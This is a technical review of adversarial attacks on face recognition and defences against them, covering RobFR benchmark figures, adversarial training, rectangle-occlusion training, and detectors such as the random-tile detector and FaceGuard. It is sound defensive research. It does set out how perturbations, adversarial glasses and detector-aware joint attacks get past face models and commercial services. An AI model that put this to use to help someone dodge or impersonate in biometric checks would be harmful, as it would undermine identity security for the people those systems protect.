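### RobFR: fifteen undefended models

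RobFR, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, is a much broader test, covering 15 undefended face models, 9 defended ones and 2 commercial services. The white-box results below are medians of the smallest perturbation that worked on each LFW pair. The main attack is 20 steps of the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random starting point.

The undefended models were right on 98.2% to 99.7% of unattacked LFW pairs. The median change needed for dodging ranged from 1.06 to 1.78 levels, and for impersonation from 0.77 to 1.41. Tests on three other face collections led to similar conclusions.

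A rough check of the figures gives mixed support to Yang and colleagues' conclusion that architecture matters more for robustness than the loss. They trained one network with five different losses and used the CosFace loss on eight different networks. For dodging, the medians ranged from 1.41 to 1.78 across the losses and from 1.17 to 1.78 across the networks, which supports the conclusion. For impersonation, they ranged from 0.92 to 1.41 across the losses and from 0.77 to 1.09 across the networks, which suggests that the loss matters more. The more useful finding may be that none of these losses or networks produced a model that could withstand even 2 levels.

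Architecture also affects transfer, as it did in the closed-set tests described earlier. In open-set tests by Tong and colleagues, whole-image attacks computed on one FaceNet model fooled another FaceNet model, trained on different data, 94% of the time. Attacks transferred only around 50% of the time between ArcFace systems with the same training data but different architectures. An operator who downloads a popular network and retrains it on private photographs therefore gets less protection against transferred attacks than they might expect.

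### RobFR: nine defended models

Six of the nine defended models used adversarial training. The other three process the photograph before passing it to an ordinary model, either by JPEG compression, by rounding pixel values to fewer levels (bit reduction), or by resizing and padding the image at random.

The table gives the median size of the smallest change that worked. The columns headed "largest change" show results for BIM, measured by the biggest change to any pixel value. The last column shows results for the Carlini–Wagner attack, measured by the root-mean-square change over the whole image. This is a kind of average, so the attacker can change some pixels a lot and others hardly at all.

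| Model | LFW accuracy | Dodging, largest change | Impersonation, largest change | Dodging, average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace-IR, undefended | 99.7% | 1.72 | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.77 | 2.23 | 0.75 |
| Bit reduction | 99.6% | 2.00 | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.56 | 4.77 | 1.86 |
| PGD training | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 | 2.06 |
| TRADES | 91.0% | 10.59 | 10.30 | 2.38 |
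| SphereFace-AT | 88.9% | 9.88 | 12.69 | 1.43 |
| AM-AT | 85.0% | 9.88 | 10.64 | 2.00 |
| CosFace-AT | 86.2% | 9.83 | 10.02 | 1.96 |
| ArcFace-AT | 87.7% | 9.89 | 11.42 | 1.86 |

Adversarial training protects a face model against the kind of attack used in training. It raises the median change needed for dodging from 1.72 levels (ArcFace-IR) to 9.89 (ArcFace-AT). Since 9.89 is above the training limit of 8, fewer than half of these attacks succeed within that limit. TRADES is slightly more robust than plain PGD training at about the same accuracy.

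The gain is smaller in the last column, where ArcFace-AT only slightly more than doubles the undefended figure. Yang and colleagues trained their models on perturbations that limit the change to each pixel, and the protection only partly carries over to attackers who can concentrate the change in fewer pixels. That is a bad sign for defending against accessories, where the attacker puts all the change in one place.

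JPEG compression and bit reduction barely lower accuracy, but they also give little protection. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, their medians were 0.75 and 0.78, within the range of the undefended models (0.54 to 0.85).

Random resizing seems to offer the best trade-off in the table. It matches ArcFace-AT in the last column and is only 0.3 percentage points less accurate than ArcFace-IR. However, its robustness figures are probably too high, because Yang and colleagues' attacks do not average the gradient over many random resizings, as an adaptive attack would.

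### What the accuracy loss means

A fall in accuracy from 99.7% to 91.3% on LFW's 6,000 pairs raises the number of errors from 18 to 522, or 29 times as many. ArcFace-AT, at 87.7%, makes 738. If its errors are split evenly between accepting strangers and rejecting true matches, it accepts about one stranger in eight. A bank would have to set a far stricter threshold and turn away many more of its own customers, but Yang and colleagues do not report how many.

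The choice of training data can't explain the loss. Zhong and Deng's ordinary ArcFace model, also trained on CASIA-WebFace, reached 99.5%.

It is harder to explain why Zhong and Deng's adversarially trained model kept 99.4% accuracy when RobFR's lost so much. The two seem similarly robust: about half of the impersonations succeeded against Zhong and Deng's model at a limit of 10 levels, and RobFR's medians for impersonation are 10 to 13. But Zhong and Deng used a strict threshold, which makes impersonation harder, and a shorter attack, so their model is probably less robust than this comparison suggests. They also fine-tuned a finished model for a short time. Some of RobFR's loss may be avoidable, but only a test of both methods under the same conditions would show how much.

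RobFR's four adversarially trained models with a margin loss were less accurate than the one with plain PGD training and slightly easier to dodge, though two of them were noticeably harder to fool with impersonation attacks. This is a little surprising, because Pang and colleagues had found that the same techniques, scaling the network's internal vectors to length one and adding a margin, helped when training a classifier of small everyday photographs. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 53.97% to 59.36%, while clean accuracy fell only from 86.75% to 86.19%.

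The proposed explanation is that a vector's length does not affect the network's answer, so fixing the length makes the inner attack change only the angle, and the network trains on stronger attacks. But the advantage shrank under some other attacks. With TRADES, it vanished under the FAB attack (53.58% without the change, 53.50% with it). The improvement may therefore depend partly on which attack the testers chose.

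Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues (*Face-Off*, 2020) also found a large loss of accuracy in a much smaller experiment. They trained a FaceNet model on 23,435 photographs of 50 people, once normally and once with attacked images making up half of the training data, and measured how often the nearest identity was the right one.

| Test photographs | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
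| LFW | 52.57% | 38% |
| VGGFace2 | 60.13% | 48.22% |
| Celeb | 82.29% | 80.41% |
| VGGFace2, attacked | 41.49% | 48.59% |

On VGGFace2, training on small perturbations lowered accuracy by 11.91 percentage points on clean photographs and raised it by 7.10 points on attacked ones. It would therefore reduce the total number of errors only if more than about 63% of all photographs were attacked. That threshold treats all errors as equally serious, but a bank would mind letting in an impostor more than asking a customer to try again.

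These figures are weak evidence of how a good face model would perform. With only 50 people to learn from, even the ordinary version was wrong on 40% of clean VGGFace2 photographs. The adversarially trained model also did as well on attacked photographs as on clean ones, which is odd. The training may have removed the attack's effect entirely, but more likely the attack was weak against that model.

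### Commercial services

Yang and colleagues also tested face services from Microsoft and Tencent, which were right on 98.8% and 99.5% of LFW pairs. They had no access to the models behind these services, so they computed perturbations of up to 8 levels on four public models and submitted the perturbed images. To make the perturbations carry over better, they blanked out four small squares around randomly chosen facial landmarks at every step of the calculation. This stops the attack from relying on the region that most influences one model.

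The attack succeeded against Microsoft's service in 76.7% of dodging attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts. Tencent's service resisted the attack better, but Yang and colleagues still did not consider it reliable enough for security-critical uses.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues checked whether such services improve with time. In August 2018 they perturbed photographs of one actor so that Microsoft's, Amazon's and Face++'s services failed to match them to him. In August 2020 they resubmitted the same photographs, and the attack still worked on all three services, to varying degrees. They concluded that the companies had not deployed defences against such attacks. That conclusion is reasonable for 2020, though it rests on pictures of one person, and the results are too old to show what the companies do now.

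### What the training costs in computing

Yang and colleagues say adversarial training takes a lot of computation but give no figure. We can estimate it by counting passes through the network. For each photograph, ordinary training needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. A nine-step attack adds nine more of each, so adversarial training takes about ten times as many passes. CASIA-WebFace has about 490,000 photographs, so going through the dataset once takes about 4.9 million of each instead of 490,000.

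Adversarial training probably takes somewhat less than ten times as long as ordinary training. A full backward pass takes roughly twice as much work as a forward pass, because it computes gradients for both the parameters and the signals inside the network. If a forward pass is one unit of work, an ordinary training step takes about 3 units. An attack step takes about 2, because it doesn't need the parameter gradients. Nine attack steps and one training step therefore take 9 × 2 + 3 = 21 units, or seven times as much work as an ordinary training step. A model that normally takes two days to train would take two to three weeks.

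Developers can train with fewer attack steps, but this is risky. Zhong and Deng trained a classifier of handwritten digits on single-step attacks. It was right on 99.9% of images under the same single-step attack but on only 3.1% under a multi-step one, so it had learned to resist little beyond the attack used in training. More careful single-step methods do better. In tests by Pang and colleagues, one called FastAT took 11 minutes to train a classifier of small photographs, which was right on 46.4% of images under a 50-step attack. Their comparable model, trained without the shortcut, was right on 51.63% under a 500-step attack.

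### Work since 2021

Adversarial training of face models has received little attention since RobFR. In 2025, *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* still used RobFR's ArcFace and CosFace models to represent this defence when testing an attack that uses generated faces. There appears to be no comparable benchmark for face models built on transformers or on large pretrained image encoders.

*StyleAT* (2026) is a recent exception. It trains face models mainly against semantic attacks, which edit what a photograph shows instead of adding faint noise, but it also adds small pixel perturbations to the edited photographs. To keep training to a few days, it uses only a few PGD steps and a semantic attack tuned for speed. The paper reports that adding the pixel perturbations did not reduce robustness to its own semantic attack, so developers may not have to choose between the two kinds of protection.

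The best recent evidence on reducing the accuracy loss comes from visual place recognition, which identifies where a photograph was taken by finding the nearest embedding in a database of known places. This is much like face identification with people who are new to the model. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) uses two models built on DINOv2, a large pretrained transformer. Changing pixel values by a single level reduced both models' share of correct first matches to 0.2% or less.

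Kira and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the original model and added a penalty, the anchor, to the training:

$$\|f_\theta(x')-f_0(x)\|^2$$

Here f_θ is the model in training, f_0 is the frozen copy, and x′ is the attacked version of photograph x. TRADES compares the attacked photograph with the current model's output for the clean one, which can drift during training. The anchor avoids this drift by using the original model's embedding instead.

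With the anchor, the two models were right on 47.3% and 55.3% of attacked validation photographs, averaged over limits of 2 and 4 levels, and lost less than 5 percentage points of clean accuracy. Plain adversarial training exceeded those figures only when it lost 13 to 14 points of clean accuracy, though it was still 6 to 9 points more robust on the test photographs at the higher limit. The anchor was also less effective on places unlike those in the training data, where the models lost 17 to 24 points of clean accuracy. A face model has the same problem when its users or cameras differ from those in its training photographs. Still, the method is simple enough to try on faces, and it fits Zhong and Deng's experience that starting from a good model and changing it gently loses little accuracy.

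### From eight levels to a pair of glasses

Yang and colleagues left glasses, stickers and masks out of RobFR because the effect of a patch depends on its position, shape and size, which makes it hard to compare many models fairly on thousands of faces. Kira and colleagues did not test patches either.

The glasses frames from 2016 covered about 6.5% of the image. If their pattern changes each of those pixels by 100 levels and leaves the rest alone, the root-mean-square change over the whole image is 100 × √0.065, or about 25 levels. The most robust model in RobFR by that measure, which was trained with TRADES, had a median of 2.38 for dodging. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because an attacker with glasses can't choose which pixels to change, but the tenfold difference suggests that training on small perturbations may not protect against glasses. When researchers tried this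 kind of training against computed glasses, it largely failed.

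## Can a model be trained to withstand glasses, stickers and masks?

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, trained face models on small perturbations and then attacked them with computed glasses. They used a closed set of 10 celebrities and a VGGFace network that correctly identified 98.9% of 470 test photographs. The attacker aimed to avoid recognition, knew the model exactly and could change only the pixels inside a pair of frames covering 6.5% of the image. The frames had the same shape as in the 2016 experiments, but Wu and colleagues added them digitally.

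The most robust of these models was trained on PGD perturbations of up to 8 levels. It correctly classified fewer than 70% of unattacked photographs, and fewer than 40% when the attacker used enough steps to optimise the glasses. Training with 50 PGD steps instead of 7 made almost no difference. With a limit of 16 levels, the network failed to learn at all.

Wu and colleagues got past that limit with a curriculum, training first at 4 levels and then at 8, 16 and 32. The curriculum models kept more of their clean accuracy (81% to 97%) but were far less robust to glasses, even after training at 32 levels.

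Randomised smoothing performed even worse. This method makes many copies of a photograph (1,000 here), adds different random noise to the pixels of each, and returns the name the model predicts most often. Its accuracy fell below 20% against fairly weak glasses attacks and often to nearly zero against strong ones.

### Why the training did not carry over

Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. One was that small perturbations are so hard to learn from that the models never became robust to any attack. The other was that the models did become robust, but to the wrong attack.

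To find out, they attacked the same kinds of model with small perturbations. When a 20-step attack could change every pixel by up to 8 levels, the curriculum model trained at 16 levels was still right on 73.6% of photographs, while the undefended model got none right. Smoothing also worked as intended. At the largest whole-image change in that test, the best smoothed model was right on 83.0% of photographs and the undefended one on 3.2%. The models had therefore learned some robustness to small perturbations, so the mismatch is the better explanation.

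### Training on rectangles

The remedy that Wu and colleagues propose is to train on an attack that looks more like an accessory. Glasses and stickers have different shapes, but both cover part of the picture with a pattern of the attacker's choosing. The simplest version is a rectangle of fixed size that the attacker can put anywhere and fill with anything. Adversarial training on such rectangles is called Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA):

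$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{R}\,\max_{p}\;L\big(f_\theta((1-M_R)\cdot x+M_R\cdot p),\,y\big)\Big]$$

R is the rectangle's position, M_R is the mask that equals 1 inside it, p is the pattern, and y is the person in photograph x. The network f has parameters θ, and L is its error. Searching for the best pattern at every position would take far too long, so DOA separates the two searches:

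1. Slide a plain grey rectangle over the photograph, 5 pixels at a time, and keep the position where the network's error is highest.
2. Leave the rectangle there and run 30 or 50 steps of PGD on its contents. Each pixel value may move by half the full range, which from mid-grey is enough to reach any colour.
3. Adjust the network to recognise the person despite the rectangle, and move on to the next photographs. Wu and colleagues went through the training data five times.

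The rectangles measured 100 × 50 or 70 × 70 pixels, each about 10% of the image. Any wrong answer counts as a success for the attack, so the developer doesn't have to guess whom an attacker will impersonate.

Moving the rectangle in steps of 5 pixels gives up to about 1,900 positions per photograph. Running 30 PGD steps at each would take some 58,000 forward and backward passes, whereas trying a grey rectangle takes one forward pass per position. A faster version calculates the gradient of the error once, adds up the squared gradients inside each possible rectangle, and tries the grey rectangle only at the 30 positions with the highest totals. Neither search is exact, because the worst place for a grey rectangle may not be the worst place for a computed pattern.

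### Results on ten known people

DOA was much more robust to glasses than small-perturbation training or smoothing. Wu and colleagues plot these results without giving exact figures. Tong and colleagues, two of whom also worked on DOA, later put the improvement at 80%, presumably in percentage points. The gradient shortcut reduced robustness slightly. The shape of the rectangle hardly mattered, as long as training used enough PGD steps.

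The researchers also tested a square patch with a single pattern, computed from 27 photographs to make anybody look like one chosen person. They pasted it at random positions and angles. The table shows the percentage of faces the models still recognised correctly, by the share of the image the patch covered.

| Model | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.3 | 80.7 | 41.2 | 19.4 | 9.8 | 5.8 |
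| Small perturbations (curriculum, 16 levels) | 94.2 | 48.3 | 34.4 | 28.9 | 23.5 | 19.0 |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.8 | 62.0 | 36.3 | 33.8 | 24.7 | 16.0 |
| DOA, 100 × 50, full search | 99.3 | 98.7 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 81.2 | 24.2 |
| DOA, 100 × 50, shortcut | 99.5 | 98.4 | 96.8 | 87.4 | 57.5 | 24.6 |
| DOA, 70 × 70, full search | 99.4 | 98.4 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 63.2 | 44.1 |
| DOA, 70 × 70, shortcut | 98.8 | 97.5 | 96.3 | 93.8 | 92.2 | 31.3 |

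When the attack covers up to 15% of the image, most versions of DOA lose little or no accuracy, and DOA barely lowers accuracy on clean images. Wu and colleagues call the model highly robust even at 20%, but accuracy there ranges from 57% to 92% across the four versions, in no obvious order, so the description fits some versions better than others. At 25%, accuracy collapses in all four. The training rectangles covered 10% of the image, so the protection extends somewhat beyond the size used in training, but not to much larger attacks.

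Training on small perturbations made the model worse against small patches. With patches covering 5% of the image, the undefended model was right on 80.7% of faces and the curriculum model on 48.3%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness is a single general quality.

The patch test is also easier for the defence than the glasses test, because one pattern had to work on everyone, from any position, whereas the glasses attack computed a new pattern for each photograph. Ten people is also a very small set, and a model choosing between only ten faces can lose a lot of information about each one and still tell them apart.

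### From rectangles to other shapes

Glasses frames are not rectangles, so the glasses result already shows some transfer between shapes. Wu and colleagues found further evidence of this on traffic signs, using an attack that put several small stickers on a stop sign. After 1,000 attack steps, the undefended classifier was right on 25% of 40 stop signs, the best smoothed one on 62.5%, and the best DOA version on 90.5%. This time, however, DOA lowered accuracy on the full range of signs from 98.7% to 92.5%.

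The transfer fails for face masks, as it did with four of the five retrained models in FACESEC. Size may be part of the reason. A mask hides much more of the face than a 10% rectangle does, and the patch results suggest that DOA fails against accessories much larger than the rectangles used in training. A developer could train on larger rectangles, but a rectangle that hides the whole face leaves the model nothing to learn from.

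### From known people to strangers

Wu and colleagues tested DOA on a model with one class for each known person. *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath, 2020) adapted patch training to verify people the model has never seen.

Arvinte and colleagues started from a weakness in the training pairs. Suppose a model must learn that two photographs show different people, and an adversarial patch covers the eyes in one of them. If one person faces left and the other right, the model can distinguish the photographs by pose and learns nothing about recognising faces behind a patch. To avoid this, they used a generator, a network that produces images. It represents a face by two separate, or "disentangled", codes, one for the person's identity and one for everything else, such as pose, hair and background. By combining one person's identity with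 the pose and background of another photograph, the generator makes pairs that differ mainly in identity.

The training loss uses four images:

$$L=\|F(x)-F(y)\|^2+\max\big(0,\;m-\|F(t)-F(u)\|^2\big)$$

F computes an image's embedding. Image x is a real photograph and y is the generator's copy of it, so their embeddings should be close. Image t is a real photograph of somebody else, and u shows the person from x with the pose and background of t, so the squared distance between the embeddings of t and u should be at least m. The training attack adds a patch to each real photograph, pushing the embedding of x away from that of y and pulling the embedding of t towards that of u.

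Arvinte and colleagues tested the trained model on 27 people from CelebA who were not in its training data, using images of only 64 × 64 pixels. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model scores a random pair of images of one person as more similar than a random pair of images of two people. Guessing gives 0.5. In the attacked columns, an impersonator wears glasses covering 2.6% of the image, a square covering 2.5% in the best position they could find, or a patch over the eyes covering 10%, with a single pattern that has to work for many impersonators.

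| Training | No attack | Glasses | Square | Eye patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pairs, no adversarial training | 0.977 | 0.590 | 0.695 | 0.657 |
| Real pairs, patches at random positions | 0.886 | 0.704 | 0.700 | 0.571 |
| DOA, 10 candidate positions | 0.967 | 0.843 | 0.831 | 0.879 |
| Generated pairs, patches at random positions | 0.978 | 0.868 | 0.850 | 0.893 |

Both DOA and the new method help a good deal against impersonation, and the difference between them is small for a test on 27 people. For every model in the table, the system also averaged the results for each face and its mirror image at test time, and chose the clearest enrolled photograph for comparison. Those two steps raised the new method's glasses figure from 0.773 to 0.868, a gain nearly four times its lead over DOA.

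Most dodgers, however, got past both methods. With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, the new method caught 25.2% of them and DOA caught 19.8%. In verification, a dodger only has to stop looking enough like their own photograph, whereas in a closed set they have to look more like another known person than like themselves.

### Where to put the patch during training

Training with randomly positioned patches failed on real pairs, which matters in practice because choosing positions at random takes so little computation. The training error kept falling while the error on new people rose. When Arvinte and colleagues searched for the most damaging positions, most were around the eyes. A random patch will often land on a cheek or the background, where the model can ignore it, so the model rarely trains on the difficult cases.

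They think random positions worked with generated pairs because the closely matched faces make up for the weaker attack. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the matched faces. Their method left about half of each batch unattacked, while the version with real pairs attacked every photograph, and that difference alone could affect whether training stabilises.

Using a search seems to matter more than making it thorough. Raising the number of candidate positions in DOA from 4 to 10 improved the eye patch result from 0.826 to 0.879 but left the other two results almost unchanged. The new method took 11 hours to train, compared with 25 for DOA, but its generator took another 14 hours, so a developer who needs only one model saves no time.

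### A harder test on ArcFace

In *Embodied Active Defense*, a different group, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), compared DOA with their own defence, which moves the camera around the face. They used DOA to retrain an ArcFace model for open-set verification and tested it on three-dimensional reconstructions of CelebA faces, with patches covering 8% of the image. Clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 79.6%. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the DOA figures and adds attacks that use only the model's scores. The table gives attack success rates on about 100 pairs of faces.

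| Attack | Impersonation, undefended | Impersonation, DOA | Dodging, undefended | Dodging, DOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM (white-box) | 100% | 95.5% | 100% | 75.3% |
| EoT (white-box) | 100% | 89.9% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GenAP (white-box) | 99% | 96.6% | 99% | 87.6% |
| 3DAdv (white-box) | 89% | 89.9% | 98% | 95.5% |
| NAttack (scores only) | 100% | 34.8% | 96% | 53.9% |
| RGF (scores only) | 100% | 16.9% | 96% | 28.1% |

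The MIM attack follows the gradient with momentum, and the EoT attack averages the gradient over random changes to the image. Wei and colleagues explain that a third attack, GenAP, uses a generator to keep the patch close to natural facial features. A fourth, 3DAdv, produces adversarial glasses that work from a range of angles. Training with DOA, a defence, helped considerably against attackers who could see only the model's scores, but hardly at all against impersonators who knew the model.

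These figures come from a mild version of DOA, so they are weaker evidence against it than they appear. During training, PGD took 10 steps of 2 levels, so it could change a pixel by at most 20 levels. Wu and colleagues had used 30 steps of 8 levels or 50 steps of 4, enough to cross most of the range from black to white. A model trained on faint patterns may well fail against strong ones, for the same reason that small-perturbation training failed in 2019.

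Some evidence suggests that the switch to unknown people matters too. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* reports results for recognising everyday objects in three dimensions, a task with known classes. There, DOA cut the success rate of white-box attacks from 94–100% to about 7%, and clean accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. A stronger adaptive attack still succeeded 59.8% of the time. However, the researchers adjusted the defences' settings for this task, so the training attack may not have been equally mild.

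*Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022) also reports results for rectangle attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of objects and animals. An adversarially trained classifier named 87.5% of the known objects correctly, but its area under the curve for telling known objects from unknown ones was 0.76. The two scores measure different things, so the gap only suggests that the classifier was worse at the second task.

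### Does ordinary occlusion help?

A method that takes less computation is to cover parts of the training faces with plain or random rectangles and skip the attack. The best evidence on whether this works comes from the version that Arvinte and colleagues trained without adversarial patches. Their training normally covers parts of many photographs with random pixels before the attack begins, and this version apparently kept that step. It was very accurate on unattacked faces but scored only 0.590 against computed glasses, not far above guessing.

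A random rectangle hides part of the face, so the model learns to recognise people without that part. A computed pattern also supplies false evidence about who the person is, and random training doesn't teach the model to disregard it. When Arvinte and colleagues tried 1,000 random patterns on the glasses and kept the one that most helped the impersonator, their fully trained model's score fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. The computed pattern lowered it to 0.868.

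Random patches may still be useful as part of a larger defence. In *Embodied Active Defense*, adding them to the moving-camera system's training reduced successful impersonations with 3DAdv glasses from 11.3% to 7.2%, and with an adaptive attack from 15.6% to 8.3%. The test used about 100 pairs, so these reductions amount to about four and seven fewer successful impersonations. RADAP, a defence that masks suspicious regions, also trains its recogniser on partly covered faces.

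### From simulated to worn accessories

No one wore glasses in any of these experiments. Wu and colleagues say they simulated the accessories and ignored printing and changes of viewpoint. Like Tong and colleagues, they regard such results as a lower bound on robustness to worn accessories. But their glasses test used a single method with at most 300 steps, so it may have missed stronger patterns.

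The three-dimensional test is somewhat more realistic because the glasses have to work as the head turns. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022), which introduced 3DAdv under the name Face3DAdv, attributes the attack's higher success to including such physical variations while computing the pattern. Of the attacks tested, DOA gave the least protection against 3DAdv. But the faces were still rendered, and printing and photographing the patterns might have weakened them enough for the retrained model to recognise the faces correctly.

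The obvious next experiment is to retrain a current open-set model on full-strength rectangles, compute adversarial glasses against that model, print them and have people wear them. No one appears to have published such a test, and the 2025 figures for DOA are the 2024 ones with more attacks added. Until someone runs it, the strong results for patch training apply only to ten known people and simulated accessories.

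## Can a detector tell that an accessory is adversarial?

Retraining a face model to withstand patches can make it worse at recognising faces without them, as DOA did with ArcFace. A detector avoids this problem because it leaves the recogniser unchanged. It is a separate classifier that gives each photograph a suspicion score before the recogniser processes it. If the score passes a threshold, the system turns the person away or tries to repair the image. The recogniser stays as accurate as before on every face that gets through, and honest users are affected only when the detector flags them by mistake.

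### What gives an accessory away

One clue is texture. Wang, Xian and colleagues, in *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* (2023), argue that different gradient-based attacks leave similar noise in the image. Attacks that use a generator network tend to leave odd colours around the eyes, nose and mouth, where face models are most sensitive. The researchers therefore trained a detector without any real attacks, using photographs of real faces, half of them spoiled with random noise or small patches of shaded colour. Their classifier scores each region of the face separately and uses the most suspicious region's score, so that a small blemish isn't averaged away.

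They avoided real attacks because detectors trained on one attack often miss others. A detector trained on FGSM images scored 99.9 out of 100 on PGD images, but 49.2 on another gradient attack and 0.0 on AdvMakeup, which uses a generator to imitate make-up.

A detector can also measure how much one region of the face influences the embedding. It covers region R with plain grey, which gives the image x_R, and checks how far the embedding moves:

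$$I_R=1-\cos(x,x_R)$$

If a stranger matches the victim only because of a pair of glasses, covering the glasses should change the embedding a lot. But the area around the eyes is important on any face, so a high I_R over glasses may be normal.

Disagreement between models may also indicate an adversarial accessory, since a pattern computed for one model may not work as well on another. *A Random-patch based Defense Strategy Against Physical Attacks for Face Recognition Systems* (Xie, Luo and Lu, 2023) cites an earlier detector that runs a second version of the face model, which gives more weight to features tied to the eyes, nose and mouth and less to other features. The detector caught 85% of adversarial glasses, with a false positive rate of 9.91%.

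The detector can use altered copies of the photograph, perhaps blurred, resized or compressed, instead of a second model. It flags the face if the copies' embeddings differ too much from the original's. This works well against faint perturbations, which depend on exact pixel values, but is probably less useful against accessories. Adversarial glasses that work when worn still work after being printed and photographed from different angles, so a little blurring is unlikely to disrupt them.

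### Why honest users make it harder

People wear ordinary glasses, make-up and medical masks all the time, so a detector has to distinguish adversarial glasses from ordinary ones, which is much harder than distinguishing glasses from a bare face. If most of the glasses in the training data are adversarial, the detector can do well by flagging all glasses. It would then score highly on test photographs of the same kind, but in a bank branch it would flag customers wearing ordinary glasses.

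A medical mask hides the nose and mouth, so it moves the embedding even when no attack is involved. Greying out the mask in the image or switching to another model may then produce the same warning signs as an attack. Make-up has no clear edge for a detector to find, and it is meant to change the colours around the eyes and mouth. A convincing test would therefore include honest users in patterned frames, heavy make-up and printed cloth masks, and report their false alarms separately.

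### The random-patch detector

Xie and colleagues built their detector specifically for accessories. The "random patches" in its name are pieces cut from the photograph, not patterns added to it, so "tiles" is a clearer word for them here. The detector works as follows:

1. Cut the 224 × 224 photograph into nine tiles with two vertical and two horizontal lines. The position of each line is random. The left-hand line, for example, can fall anywhere between a sixth and a half of the way across.
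2. Enlarge each tile to full size and pass it to a small, standard image classifier, such as ResNet-18 or MobileNet.
3. Reject the face if the classifier flags even one of the nine tiles.

During training, a tile counts as fully attacked if it contains more than 800 pixels of the accessory, about 1.6% of the photograph. Tiles with fewer get a partial label. The classifier trains on six tiles from each photograph, which are chosen at random if the face is clean and by how much of the accessory they contain if it is attacked.

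The method is meant to make an attacker fool the detector nine times instead of once, without knowing where the cuts will be. It uses only one small network, and the operator doesn't have to retrain the face model.

Xie and colleagues took one photograph of each of 2,622 people from the VGGFace collection and kept 526 for testing. They computed adversarial glasses and adversarial hats, which cover the forehead, against an ArcFace model, for dodging and impersonation. They compared the random tiles with nine equal tiles and with an ordinary detector that looks at the whole image. The table gives the share of attacks that got past each detector, with ranges covering the networks they tried.

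| What the attacker knows | Accessory | Whole image | Equal tiles | Random tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the face model | Hat | 0–0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Only the face model | Glasses | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also the detection method | Hat | 8.7–46.6% | 0% | 0–3.8% |
| Also the detection method | Glasses | 3.3–18.5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.6% |
| Also the detector's parameters | Hat | 100% | 95.3% | 59.1% |
| Also the detector's parameters | Glasses | 99.1% | 68.6% | 36.5% |

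The random-tile detector caught 100% of the attacks that weren't designed to evade it. But so did most versions of the ordinary detector, which was almost useless once the attacker knew its parameters. The 100% figure is therefore very little evidence of how secure either detector is.

For the other rows, Xie and colleagues used a joint attack, which misleads the face model and lowers the suspicion score at the same time. When only the method had leaked, the attacker trained a detector of the same type on the same photographs and computed patterns against that. The tiles were very good at stopping this, but less so when the attack gave more weight to fooling the detector. With 100 times the weight, the share of glasses that got past one version of the random-tile detector rose from 0.6% to 9.1%, and the share of hats from 0% to 3.1%.

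That matters for the last two rows, where the attack used only the lowest weight, so the figures of 59.1% and 36.5% are probably too low. An attacker who knew the parameters could raise the weight and average the gradient over many random cuts, and might well get past the detector most of the time.

However, an accessory that gets past the detector doesn't necessarily fool the recogniser, and Xie and colleagues did not count how many did both. The adversarial glasses computed for impersonation reached an average cosine similarity of about 0.30 with the victim, which is just enough for the threshold of 0.28 mentioned earlier but not for a stricter one. Designing the glasses to evade the detector barely reduced this similarity. The average was 0.305 for glasses designed without regard to the detector and 0.303 for those designed to evade the random tiles.

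The ResNet-18 version of the random-tile detector flagged none of the 526 clean photographs, though with so few photographs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Two other experiments produced more false alarms. A version trained on photographs from CelebA wrongly flagged 3.75% of clean VGGFace photographs. Another version, trained on adversarial patterns in random shapes, caught every hat and pair of glasses even though it hadn't seen those shapes in training, but it wrongly flagged 4.37% of clean VGGFace photographs (and only 0.2% of those from CelebA). These two experiments are probably better guides to practice, since an operator can't know in advance what the attacker will wear.

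Xie and colleagues give no separate figures for honest people in ordinary glasses, hats, make-up or medical masks. They also added all the accessories digitally, which can make a detector look better than it is.

### FaceGuard

A few years earlier, *FaceGuard* (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2020) had combined detection with repair. It trains three networks together. A generator invents attacks, a detector learns to tell them from real faces, and a purifier learns to undo them. *FaceGuard* describes this as self-supervised because it needs no collection of existing attacks.

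The generator takes a photograph x and a list of random numbers z, and produces a small perturbation G(x, z) that makes a face model stop recognising the person. A generator trained only to do this might settle on one kind of perturbation, and the detector would then learn to spot only that kind. To prevent this, Deb and colleagues added a term that rewards variety:

$$L_{div}=-\frac{\|G(x,z_1)-G(x,z_2)\|_1}{\|z_1-z_2\|_1}$$

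The term is lowest when two different lists of random numbers, z₁ and z₂, produce very different perturbations of the same photograph. The purifier works against the generator by learning to change the attacked image so that it matches the original person again.

Only faces with a high suspicion score go through the purifier before they reach the recogniser. This spares most honest users' photographs from alterations that could make them harder to recognise.

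Deb and colleagues tested FaceGuard on six attacks that it hadn't seen in training. It detected them with 99.81% accuracy on LFW, 98.73% on CelebA and 99.35% on FFHQ, another face dataset. Repair was much less successful. With the threshold set to accept one stranger in 1,000, ArcFace correctly matched 99.82% of unattacked pairs of the same person. The attacks cut this to 34.27% on average, and FaceGuard raised it to 77.46%. That recovered about two thirds of the loss, but more than a fifth of the attacked pairs still weren't matched.

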